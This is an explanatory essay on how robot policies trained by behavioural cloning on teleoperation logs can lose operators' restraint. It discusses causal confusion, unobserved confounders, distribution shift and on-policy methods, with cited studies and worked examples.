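# What human restraint is lost when teleoperation logs train autonomous policies

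## What a teleoperation log records and how a policy is trained on it

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, as drone crews, remote drivers and surgeons at a robot's console do. Robotics companies now also hire people to operate robots this way so that recordings of what they do can be used to train a program to do the same job alone. Operators also hold back at times, by waiting for someone to pass, easing off when something resists, or deciding not to begin. Whether the program holds back in the same situations depends on what the recordings contain and how they are used in training.

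*AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 56 Toyota service robots that operators control from remote centres. Each robot has a wheeled base, one arm and a gripper. The operator moves a "leader" arm whose joints correspond one to one with those of the robot's arm, so bending the leader bends the robot's arm. A handheld game controller moves the base, turns the head and works the gripper. In a typical task, stocking a shelf with bottles, the operator follows a fixed sequence of steps, such as moving to the shelf and grasping a bottle. The system records when each step begins and ends and whether it succeeded.

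A teleoperation log is the stored record of such a session. In the dataset that Takanami and colleagues released, the log has ten entries per second. Each entry holds a colour image from the robot's head and another from its hand, the positions of eight joints, and the operator's command, written as eleven numbers. It also holds the force and twist at the wrist and the speed, current and temperature of the motors. Each entry is labelled with a written instruction, whether the attempt succeeded, and the identity of the site and the robot.

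That is a rich log by the standards of the field. Of the ten datasets that Takanami and colleagues compare, only theirs and RH20T include synchronised force readings. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), RH20T also includes sound, which is unusual. The shelf-stocking log has no sound. It also doesn't record what a supervisor told the operator before the shift, what colleagues said over the radio, whether the operator knew that the man by the shelf was unsteady on his feet, or how much the operator feared being blamed for a broken bottle. A program trained on the log may not use every channel in it. The program that Takanami and colleagues trained uses camera images and the state of the robot's joints, but not the wrist-force readings.

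Something like an industry now produces these logs. The shelf-stocking fleet alone has produced 80,809 hours, of which 15,952 were used for training. *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?* (Owens, 2026) reports that the Tokyo firm Telexistence has placed more than 300 robots with Japanese convenience-store chains and uses the sessions in which people steer them through real work as training data. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) counts more than 70 robot training grounds operating in China by the end of June 2026 and 46 more planned or under construction. A robot centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

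The total amount of teleoperation data is harder to establish. Zhang cites an industry estimate of about 500,000 hours of real-world interaction data in China, but it does not separate teleoperation from other methods, which can supply most of a model's training data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned first from over 100,000 hours of people using handheld grippers, with no robot present, and then from a smaller set that included some 7,200 hours of the company's own robot data.

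### Behavioural cloning

A policy is the program that turns what a machine senses into its next action. The most common way to train one from a log is behavioural cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as an ordinary prediction problem in which engineers collect demonstrations, choose a model, and adjust it until its predictions match the operator's actions. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe cloning and related methods as the main basis of large-scale robot control today.

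Suppose the log holds N moments, and at moment i the machine observed oᵢ while the operator took action aᵢ. Write π(a | o) for the probability that the policy gives to action a when it observes o. Cloning chooses the policy that makes this average as high as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

If the operator drove on in 95 of 100 moments that look identical to the cameras and waited in the other 5, the formula's average is highest when the policy gives waiting a probability of 5 per cent. The policy will then wait about one time in twenty, at random, whether or not it needs to. For continuous actions such as speed, a common variant minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) writes out this variant for a robot that drives among people. On the same 100 moments, it produces the mean action, which is 95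 per cent of full speed, every time. The policy therefore never waits, and it always drives at a speed the operator never used.

Newer policies avoid the averaging by learning the whole distribution of possible actions, so "go" and "wait" can remain separate options. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, gives teleoperation data as an example of data with several such options. Most current systems also produce actions in short runs called chunks. Park and Levine found in simulation that policies that took a new observation before every action failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that executed 25 actions at a time did far better. But a policy that executes a chunk without new observations presumably cannot stop for anything that appears partway through it.

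In *LocoPilot* (Langella, Minelli and colleagues, 2026), a policy replaces the operator of a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. Eleven numbers command the whole robot: two for walking speed, one for turning, one for body tilt, six for the arm's joints and one for the gripper. During data collection, the operator sets these numbers with hand controls. After training, a single policy sets them, and everything downstream of them stays the same. The team recorded 289 demonstrations of picking up or pushing a cube and trained the policy on 258 of them. In trials the team judged by eye, the policy succeeded in the simplest cases, but it sometimes carried the cube in the wrong direction when the target left the camera's view.

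Two features of this design are relevant to restraint. The operator sees exactly the camera images that the log stores, which removes one common mismatch. But the operator also feels contact force through the leader arm, and the exported demonstrations (images, robot state, action, instruction) do not list that force. The operator can suspend the connection to the robot at any time, but none of the eleven numbers represents doing so. A policy using the same interface can command zero speed but cannot hand the task back.

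### Distribution shift and on-policy imitation

A robot policy can have low error on held-out data and still have high error in use, unlike an ordinary predictor. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that this happens because the robot's last action alters its next input. A small mistake leads to a situation slightly unlike any in the log, where the next mistake is more likely. The difference between the situations in the log and those the policy brings about is called distribution shift.

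*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard measure of how a cloned policy's mistakes accumulate. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations its expert met, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one early error can spoil every later step. For a thirty-second task with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, multiplying the number of decisions by the error rate gives 0.3 mistakes, while the worst case is 90. Real tasks usually produce fewer mistakes than the worst case, but more of the same data may not help. When Ross and colleagues cloned a person's steering in a kart-racing game, extra laps brought no improvement, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries.

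Their second test, on a Super Mario game, shows how a careful expert can cause the gap. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player's training data had no examples of what to do when pressed up against one, and the player often got stuck there. The same problem seems possible with restraint. If an operator always slows down three metres from a person, the log contains no example of what to do at half a metre.

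Cloning is a form of off-policy imitation, meaning that it uses the stored log alone. On-policy imitation lets the learner act during training and corrects it in the situations it reaches. The best-known procedure is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's log.
2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
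3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. But in the second step, the policy has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them. This is workable in a game because the game can put a fallen kart back on the road.

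On-policy training also has limits when the expert knows something the learner does not. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove that on-policy methods can eventually match such an expert where off-policy methods may fail, but only if the learner can gradually infer the hidden information from what it observes and can recover from its early errors. The second condition matters here because much human restraint exists to prevent errors that cannot be recovered from.

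### Restraint and its trace in the log

Restraint here means an operator's choice to wait, slow down, use less force, stop, or not begin when the machine could have proceeded. It includes refusing an instruction. The table lists the forms of restraint, with hypothetical examples from the shelf-stocking task.

| Form | Example | What reaches the log |
|---|---|---|
| Not starting | The operator leaves the robot parked while a shopper stands at the shelf | Usually nothing, since no session begins |
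| Waiting | The arm holds still until the shopper steps back | Near-identical images and near-zero commands |
| Slowing | The base creeps past a child | Smaller movements, much like those of an unskilled operator |
| Limiting force | The operator stops pushing when a bottle jams | Wrist force, if the robot measures it |
| Stopping | The operator abandons a placement halfway | An unfinished step, probably with a failure label |
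| Refusing an instruction | The operator will not shelve a leaking bottle | No episode, or movements that do not fit the instruction |

All of these are rare beside ordinary movement, and behaviour cloning weights every recorded moment equally. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show that if a behaviour makes up a share ρ of the data, the policy's average error on it can be as large as the overall training error divided by ρ. For a behaviour that fills one per cent of the log, the error can be a hundred times the overall figure. They also trained a simulated arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. Cutting one position from 21 demonstrations to 9, with the total held at 63, significantly lowered success at that position in all three cases. A program supplied these demonstrations and none of the behaviours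 involved caution, so the result applies to restraint only by analogy. Parekh and colleagues draw that analogy themselves, using the example of jaywalking pedestrians in driving data. Giving rare behaviours more weight helps, but someone must first be able to identify them.

Restraint is hard to pick out because so much of it looks like inaction. Takanami and colleagues monitor "hesitation", along with tremor, as a defect in movement quality. Owens reports that reviewers at Telexistence discarded 91 of 183 demonstrations of a block-picking task, some because the robot sat idle for long stretches and others because a person's hand came into view. Those deletions are sensible for teaching a robot to pick up blocks, but they also remove moments when a person was close to the robot, which is when an example of holding back would be most useful.

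The outcome also does not help to sort good pauses from bad ones, because restraint succeeds when something does not happen. A label can record that the bottle reached the shelf, but if the operator paused on the way and nobody was hurt, the log looks the same whether the pause prevented an injury or the operator was distracted.

Developers have reason to distrust pauses, because a policy learns bad habits from logs as readily as good ones. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. Rudin runs a company built on a rival method, learning by trial and error in simulation, and so has an interest in this conclusion. But Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, also describes teleoperation as clunky and often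 without touch, and mentions accidents in which operators forgot they were controlling a robot. Slowness in a log may come from care or from a poor view of the gripper, and cloning copies it in either case.

### Four ways to lose it

An operator might stop the arm because a child is reaching towards the same shelf. Even if the recorded images clearly show the child, the policy may learn to associate stopping with something else that was present each time, such as a warning lamp that lights up whenever the arm halts. Researchers call this causal confusion.

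An operator might also stop the robot because a parent shouted. If the robot has no microphone, the log records the stop but not the shout. The literature calls the shout unobserved context because it affected the operator's action but was never among the policy's inputs. The policy can at best reproduce the stop at random.

The stop itself may also be missing from the training data. Idle-frame removal may cut the still moments from the recording, or a filter may drop the whole attempt because the bottle never reached the shelf. In the data of Takanami and colleagues, failures account for 0.8 per cent of the raw sessions, 0.06 per cent of the training episodes and none of the public release. If the operator saw the child early and never began, nothing was recorded.

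Finally, someone other than the operator may have exercised the restraint. A shop manager might keep the robot switched off until the after-school crowd has gone, so the operator never has to decide whether to run it around children. The log then shows a robot working without interruption in an aisle with no children in it. Even complete sensor data would not include the manager's rule, so a policy trained faithfully on the log would not learn it.

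## The brake-light experiment: when the reason for stopping is recorded but misread

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings. One receives the full camera image, including the windscreen and dashboard, while the other receives it with the dashboard masked. A lamp on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the lamp is on, even though the pedestrian who made the driver brake is in view.

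The car is an illustration, and the paper's experiments use video games and simple simulated bodies. To see why the fault is plausible, suppose the driver brakes for five seconds and the log has ten entries per second. The lamp is off in the first of the 50 entries, when the driver is just pressing the pedal, and on in the other 49. A policy that brakes whenever the lamp is on therefore matches the driver in 49 of the 50 entries. But when that policy drives, the lamp comes on only after the policy has braked, so the policy never begins to brake.

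### Why held-out demonstrations do not reveal the fault

De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They divide what the camera records into factors, such as the pedestrian's position, the lamp and the colour of the bonnet. Arrows run from some of these factors to the driver's action. The rest are nuisance variables, which do not influence the driver but may still correlate with the driver's action.

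The brake light is correlated with braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The pedestrian was in the road and the driver braked, so the light is on now. The pedestrian is still in the road, so the driver is still braking. The previous observation and action are together a confounder, a common cause that links two things when neither causes the other.

Developers usually test a cloned policy on demonstrations they kept out of training. Those demonstrations come from the same driver, so the brake light and the braking still occur together, and a policy that follows the light passes. Once the policy drives, the light reflects the policy's own previous action and no longer reliably predicts the right one, whereas the pedestrian's presence still does.

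Switching the lamp on by hand would show that it doesn't cause braking, because the driver would not brake. In the notation of causal inference, p(A | do(X)) is the probability of action A when someone sets X rather than just observes it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get these probabilities right only if it has the right causal graph.

An ordinary log contains no such experiments, and statistical tests on the log may not make up for their absence. In MountainCar, a game about driving an underpowered car up a hill, the two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and a nuisance variable carried 0.654. A common test for false causes measures how much information remains after accounting for the confounder. All three inputs then fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes along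 with the nuisance variable. It fails here because the previous state and action fully determine the game's present state, which therefore adds no information beyond them.

### Tests in games and simulated driving

De Haan and colleagues produced the fault on purpose by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. They did this in MountainCar, in Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The expert demonstrations came from programs trained by trial and error.

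All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out actions better but played worse than the one without it.

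The misleading cue in these tests was planted deliberately. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a case where the cue arose from an ordinary design choice, reported in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). That team trained policies to imitate the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving. The policies received a front camera image and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In one version, the plan also showed where the car itself had recently been. In the results below, "perplexity" measures error in predicting the expert's actions, and an "intervention" means the game's own driver took over because the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds.

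| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but had almost twice as many collisions. Collision counts varied widely between runs, but a version of the plan with north always at the top gave the same pattern.

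The cause is less certain. De Haan and colleagues call the figures strong evidence of causal confusion, since the car's past positions reveal its past actions. Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the expert's data. They also found that adding a road map cut the distance to 218.94 without improving perplexity, so some of the harm from extra input may be unrelated to past actions. The expert was a program, so the figures concern driving in general rather than human caution.

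### Choosing among candidate causes

Covering the lamp would cure the car in the example, but someone has to know that the lamp is the problem. De Haan and colleagues propose a way to find out:

1. Divide the observation into separate factors. For the Atari games, a compression network reduced each observation to 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Treat every combination of factors as a candidate causal graph. Each factor is either a cause or not, so n factors give 2ⁿ candidates. The pedestrian, the lamp and the bonnet colour give eight.
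3. Train one network to cover all the candidates. At each training step, pick a candidate at random, blank out the factors it excludes, tell the network which ones are missing, and train it to predict the expert's action from the rest.
4. Choose among the candidates, either by asking the expert or by trial runs.

In the version with an expert, the researchers run a mixture of the candidate policies, find the moments where the candidates disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. For the car, a useful moment would have a pedestrian ahead and the lamp off. The researchers then select the candidate that best matches the expert's answers. In the version with trial runs, one candidate at a time controls the machine for a whole episode and receives a total score, and later trials favour factors associated with high scores.

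Thirty factors give more than a billion candidates, far too many to try. The method therefore assumes that including a factor changes a candidate's score by a fixed amount, whatever else the candidate includes. It then has to estimate only one weight per factor.

With trial runs, the method identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper and performed nearly as well as an unconfused policy after tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy trained on the same compressed images without the misleading number, and on Enduro it improved on the confused policy. GAIL, a rival method that lets the learner act and compares its behaviour with the expert's, showed no sign of causal confusion on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes.

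Asking the expert closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, but it took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. It did not work on the Atari games. The researchers suspect agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for the game's score.

The method also depends on its first step. Scrambling MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several factors lowered the score from −137 to −145 after trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after questions to the expert.

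For restraint, the trial runs are the harder requirement to accept. They expose a car that follows the lamp when it fails to brake, which is tolerable only in a simulator. The score must also account for whatever the operator was protecting. If a shelf-stocking robot earns points only for bottles shelved, the highest-scoring policy may well be one that ignores shoppers.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither the questions nor the score. Whoever collects the demonstrations varies the starting conditions, for instance by placing pedestrians in different positions. The method keeps a factor only if both the factor and the expert's actions depend on the same feature of the starting state. At the start, the lamp does not depend on where a pedestrian stands, so the method masks it. If its assumptions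 hold, the method never masks a true cause, but Pfrommer and colleagues applied it only to two simple control tasks. It also needs demonstrations from chosen starting points, which an existing archive of teleoperation logs is unlikely to have.

### Cars that do not restart, and policies that copy themselves

The same confusion can arise without a lamp. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) trained policies in a driving simulator on a camera image and the car's current speed. In the log, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later, so cloning links zero speed with not accelerating. Some of the trained cars stopped and never started again, which the researchers called the inertia problem. Making the network also predict the car's speed from the image helped, but some cars still got stuck.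 A later remedy, in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), trained part of the network to decide between stopping and going, but a few cars still stalled at traffic lights.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified the previous action as the usual misleading cue and called the result the copycat problem. If a driver waits at a red light and moves off on green, a policy that repeats the last recorded action is wrong only when the driver moves off. The policy can infer that action from two successive images, even without a direct record of it. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion as names for the same thing, although the brake lamp shows that the misleading cue can also be an object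 in the scene.

Wen and colleagues also devised a test for copying. They trained a small network to predict the cloned policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, and did the same for the expert. In all six simulated tasks, the cloned policy was more predictable than its expert. Some of the simulated cheetahs never started moving.

Their remedy works from the log alone. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and training discourages the policy from carrying any information about that action beyond what the next action reveals. On Hopper, one version of this remedy had about ten times the held-out error of plain cloning but more than twice the reward (683 against 293), so a developer choosing between them by held-out error would have picked plain cloning, the worse policy. However, the gains were not significant when the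 input was images. In the same comparison, the method of de Haan and colleagues could not run on two of the six tasks and scored below plain cloning on the other four.

### Asking people for their reasons

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) argues that the teacher should supply the missing information. If a bowl always stands beside the cup during demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl. When the researchers tested existing methods on such a task, removing the bowl could make the robot fail. In their own system, people attach markers to the objects that matter and describe aloud what they are attending to. Training uses this information to filter the camera images, and the finished policy needs neither markers nor speech. The researchers report higher success rates than the alternatives, especially in unfamiliar arrangements, and less total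 teaching time.

An operator could use the same system to explain a pause, but only if they thought to mention it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee will mark the cup and the machine, but may not mark the colleague whose hand is sometimes in the way. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar problem for large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It measures how strongly a model's actions depend on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task. If whoever defines relevance considers only the task's objects, a bystander counts as irrelevant, and a policy that ignores the bystander scores better.

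### Whether more data removes the problem

This fault persists. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual content as an unsolved problem in vision-language-action models. *Workspace Models* (2026) warns that giving a robot policy a long history can still lead to causal confusion and copying. Researchers still disagree about whether larger and more varied training data will make such cues harmless.

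The best evidence that it will is in *MEM*, a 2026 paper from the company Physical Intelligence. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues gave a large vision-language-action model a memory of recent images, the kind of input that had often made policies worse. The model matched its memoryless predecessor on difficult manipulation tasks and did much better on tasks that required remembering. Torne and colleagues credit this largely to varied training data, including robot episodes of differing quality and speed and videos from the internet. When they added the memory only in the final stage of training, the model used it less well.

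That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary data diversity alone. The training data also included the policy's own runs and people's corrections of its mistakes. Such data shows what to do after the policy's own actions, where a misleading cue is most likely to fail. The result therefore does not show that more operator logs alone would be enough. The tasks, which included cleaning kitchens and folding laundry, also did not test whether the robot held back when it should.

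*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the older pattern on real robots. Across four tasks that required memory, policies given a plain history of images succeeded 12.8 per cent of the time on average, against 14.4 per cent for policies given only the current image. Some stalled after opening a drawer, and others mimed dropping marshmallows with nothing in the gripper. In a simulated task of typing a password, the researchers trained the network to track how many buttons it had pressed, which was the information it needed. Its accuracy on held-out demonstrations rose, but its success rate in use fell from about 56 to 19 per cent.

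The researchers blame a lack of coverage, since skilled operators produce few of the histories that a clumsy policy creates. On one task, swapping mugs at a coffee machine, extra demonstrations first made the policy with plain history worse, but eventually brought it level with the researchers' own method, which keeps only a few important past moments.

So variety helps when it separates the cue from the action. Demonstrations with the bowl in different places would do that in the cup example. More ordinary driving would only slowly separate the brake lamp from braking, because the lamp comes on with the brake in every car, and the one entry per stop that could correct the policy would still make up the same small share of the log.

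Codevilla and colleagues saw driving policies do worse in some conditions when the training log grew without becoming much more varied. They compared policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of simulated driving, all from one town. On empty streets in a new town and new weather, the share of trips completed fell from about 91 per cent with 10 hours of data to 55 per cent with 100, and the share that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 per cent. But in the new town under familiar weather, the extra data helped slightly, and results varied considerably between training runs. The policies were also small by today's standards.

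In moderate traffic, in the same new town and weather, the policy trained on 100 hours hit pedestrians on 2 per cent of trips, against 6.7 per cent for the policy trained on 10. This drop may reflect more time standing still rather than greater care, because the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 6 to 28 per cent. On the empty streets, where the longer training had left many cars stalled, it also raised the rate of running red lights from 64 to 78 per cent.

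## The unheard car horn: when the reason for waiting is not recorded

The dashboard lamp misled the policy even though the pedestrian was visible, but sometimes the log does not record the driver's reason at all. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that self-driving cars rely on cameras or laser scanners, while human demonstrators can also hear. A driver may brake because of a horn or screeching tyres, and a policy trained on a log without sound may link the braking to something that happened to be in view.

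The missing sound does no harm if a policy can work it out from the rest of the log. In the numerical version of the example, another car may be in front, behind or to the side, each with a probability of one half. A horn sounds when an odd number of these places is occupied. The driver always takes the right action, which depends only on the horn. A policy with cameras on all three places can work out when the horn sounds, so it can match the driver exactly. Without the side camera, the number of cars is as likely to be odd as even, whatever the other cameras show. Every policy is then right only half the time, and neither more data nor a larger network would change that. The odd-number rule is artificial because it makes one missing camera remove all the information about the horn, while a real car would usually lose only some of it.

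### When other recordings can replace the missing reason

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for a single decision. It starts from a causal diagram like the one de Haan and colleagues used. The diagram shows the operator's action, everything that influenced it, and the outcome the operator cared about, such as whether anyone was hurt. Some of the influences, and the outcome itself, may be missing from the log. The test has two steps:

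1. Erase the arrows that lead out of the action. Any link that remains between the action and the outcome exists because something else affects both. An approaching car, for example, makes the driver brake and also makes braking necessary.
2. Look for recorded variables that account for all the remaining links, so that anyone who knew their values would learn nothing more about the outcome from the operator's choice.

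If such variables exist, a policy that predicts the operator's action from them alone will do as well as the operator. Without them, the diagram cannot guarantee that a policy will match the operator, although Zhang and colleagues show that the logged data sometimes can.

Behavioural cloning passes this test when the policy receives everything that influenced the operator. Omitting an influence that doesn't affect the outcome is also harmless. For example, if an operator pauses whenever a favourite song comes on the radio, the log doesn't record the reason, but nobody is worse off if the policy doesn't reproduce those pauses.

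Zhang and colleagues use the example of drone footage of a motorway, which shows the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights, which the drivers behind them watch. In a numerical version where the right action depends on the light, a policy that copies the recorded behaviour perfectly succeeds only half the time, while the driver always succeeds. If the outcome did not depend on the light, positions and speeds would be enough.

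Kumor and colleagues extend the test to a series of decisions, where a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier wrong guess. In one of their examples, a policy makes its first decision without a piece of information the expert had. The policy can still match the expert if a substitute for that information arrives before the second decision, but no policy is guaranteed to do so if it arrives afterwards.

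A policy can fail the test and still do well. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random worlds for each of four diagrams, and policies with the wrong inputs differed from the expert's average result by less than 0.3 percentage points. The examples in which success falls by half are deliberately extreme. Cases that call for restraint may often be closer to these examples, because a single hidden fact, such as a person standing out of sight, can decide whether it is safe to go ahead.

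The test also relies on someone drawing the diagram correctly, including the parts missing from the log. A developer who forgets that drivers can hear will leave the horn out of the diagram, and the log may then wrongly pass the test.

### A thousand doorways

In an invented example, an operator steers a delivery robot up to closed doors 1,000 times, and every approach looks identical to the robot's cameras. In 100 of them, the operator hears someone behind the door over an audio link and waits, but the log does not store the audio. In the other 900, the operator sends the robot in. The table compares policies that might replace the operator, counting each approach as one decision.

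| Policy | Entries on the 100 people | Needless waits at the other 900 doors | Agreement with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enters | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Waits at random one time in ten | about 90 | about 90 | 82% |
| Waits at random half the time | about 50 | about 450 | 50% |
| Always waits | 0 | 900 | 10% |
| Hears what the operator heard | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Cloning by the formula given earlier produces the policy that waits one time in ten. If developers then have that policy take its most likely action each time, it always enters. Scoring policies by their agreement with held-out demonstrations also favours the one that always enters, because any increase in waiting lowers the score of a policy that cannot hear.

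The random waits may also be too short to help anyone. If the policy made a new, independent decision ten times a second, with the same one-in-ten chance of waiting, it would stand still for a full second about once in ten billion attempts.

Suppose the cameras showed a shadow under the door for 80 of the 100 people, and in no other case. A policy that waited only when there was a shadow would agree with the log 98 per cent of the time. That score would look excellent, but the other 2 per cent would be the 20 cases in which the policy entered on a person.

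### A policy that treats its own actions as evidence

A robot that starts through a door gains information as it moves, because the door opens and the person comes into view. A policy that remembers recent observations might then recognise the reason to wait, late but still in time. Swamy and colleagues used a five-armed bandit, a game named after the slot machine, to study whether imitation learning can use such late information.

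In each round, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after every pull it gets a sometimes wrong signal of whether the lever was correct. A learner that tried all the levers often enough could work out which one is correct.

Swamy and colleagues compared two learners that differ in one term. Each keeps a posterior, the probability that each lever is the correct one, and updates it after every pull. Here c is the correct lever, aᵢ is the learner's i-th pull, and oᵢ is the signal that followed.

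Off-policy: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ P(expert pulls aᵢ | c) × P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

On-policy: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

The extra term in the off-policy formula is correct for a history that the expert produced, because the expert knew the right lever and each pull is evidence of which lever that is. The learner's own pulls provide no such evidence, but the off-policy learner has trained only on the expert's histories, so it treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them.

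Suppose an expert pulls the correct lever 96 per cent of the time and each of the other four 1 per cent of the time, and the signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The learner first pulls lever 3, chosen at random. The lever is incorrect, and the signal is negative. The on-policy learner lowers its estimate of the probability that lever 3 is correct from 20 to about 10 per cent. The off-policy learner raises its estimate to about 91 per cent, because an expert would hardly ever have pulled lever 3 unless it were correct. It will therefore probably pull lever 3 again, and a second negative signal would raise its estimate above 99 per cent.

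This is latching, in which a policy repeats its own last action. In some of the settings Swamy and colleagues tried, the off-policy learner chose a lever at random and never switched, so after 2,000 pulls it was still right only one time in five. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting where the signal carried any information.

Small changes in the settings determined whether the off-policy learner latched. In the invented example, each repeated pull counts 96 to 1 in favour of lever 3, while a negative signal counts only 7 to 3 against it. If the signal were wrong once in 200 pulls, a negative signal would count 199 to 1 against the lever, and the learner would stop pulling it. Swamy and colleagues found that the off-policy learner succeeded with a wider range of signals when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's pulls were weaker evidence. So a careful, consistent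 operator, whom a company would presumably prefer, may produce logs that make latching more likely.

At the doorway, the operator keeps moving when they hear nobody, so a robot in the log that was moving a moment ago nearly always had a clear path. A policy trained on the log can then treat its own movement as a sign that the operator heard nobody, even if it started forward without evidence that the path was clear. A weak visual cue, such as a turning door handle, may not be enough to make it stop.

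The same problem appeared when Swamy and colleagues trained simulated bodies to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. One learner could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Five steps of history should have helped it find the target, but they made the cloned policy worse. The performance of DAgger, an on-policy method, did not decline as sharply.

### When the first mistake cannot be undone

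The guarantee for on-policy learning applies to the learner's average performance over a very long episode. If the first five of 2,000 pulls are wrong, the success rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point, and over a long enough episode the loss disappears. A wrong pull also doesn't change the game, so the learner can explore without lasting harm.

For tasks in general, Swamy and colleagues show that the on-policy learner's long-run shortfall is at most its remaining error multiplied by a recovery factor, which is the most performance the expert could lose in correcting a single mistake. That loss is small if the robot has bumped an empty trolley, but if it has knocked someone down, the expert may be unable to put things right at all. A robot that injures someone in its first second and then works without fault for a week would still have a nearly perfect average.

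On-policy training would also help little at the closed door. If the operator corrected the policy in all 1,000 approaches, they would label 100 images "wait" and 900 others that looked the same "enter", so the policy would learn nothing beyond what cloning had already taught it. Corrections become useful once the door is partly open and the person is visible, because the policy can then learn to stop or back out. Whether that is soon enough depends on the robot's speed and the person's position.

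A robot that cannot hear needs to be more careful than an operator who can. It could open the door a few centimetres and look before deciding. But the operator has no reason to do that, so the log would contain no demonstration of it for the policy to learn from.

### When the hidden reason becomes more common

Suppose the operator recorded the 1,000 approaches at night, and the company then runs the robot during the day, when 300 of every 1,000 doors have someone behind them. The policy that always enters will do so with someone behind the door 300 times instead of 100, and the policy that waits one time in ten will do so about 270 times. The two policies still agree with the night-time log 90 and 82 per cent of the time, respectively, so testing on that log would not reveal the change.

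*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a more surprising failure. In its setting, the deployed policy can observe information that is missing from the log. A company might fit occupancy sensors to the doors after collecting its log. The policy can then tell whether a room is occupied, but no demonstration shows what the operator did in occupied rooms.

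GAIL and similar methods train the policy to match the log's overall behaviour, which here means entering 90 per cent of the time. If one room in ten is occupied, the policy can match the log by waiting at the occupied rooms. But if nine rooms in ten are occupied during the day, it would match the log by entering the occupied rooms and waiting at the empty ones. It would then reproduce the log's proportions exactly while entering an occupied room on 900 of every 1,000 approaches.

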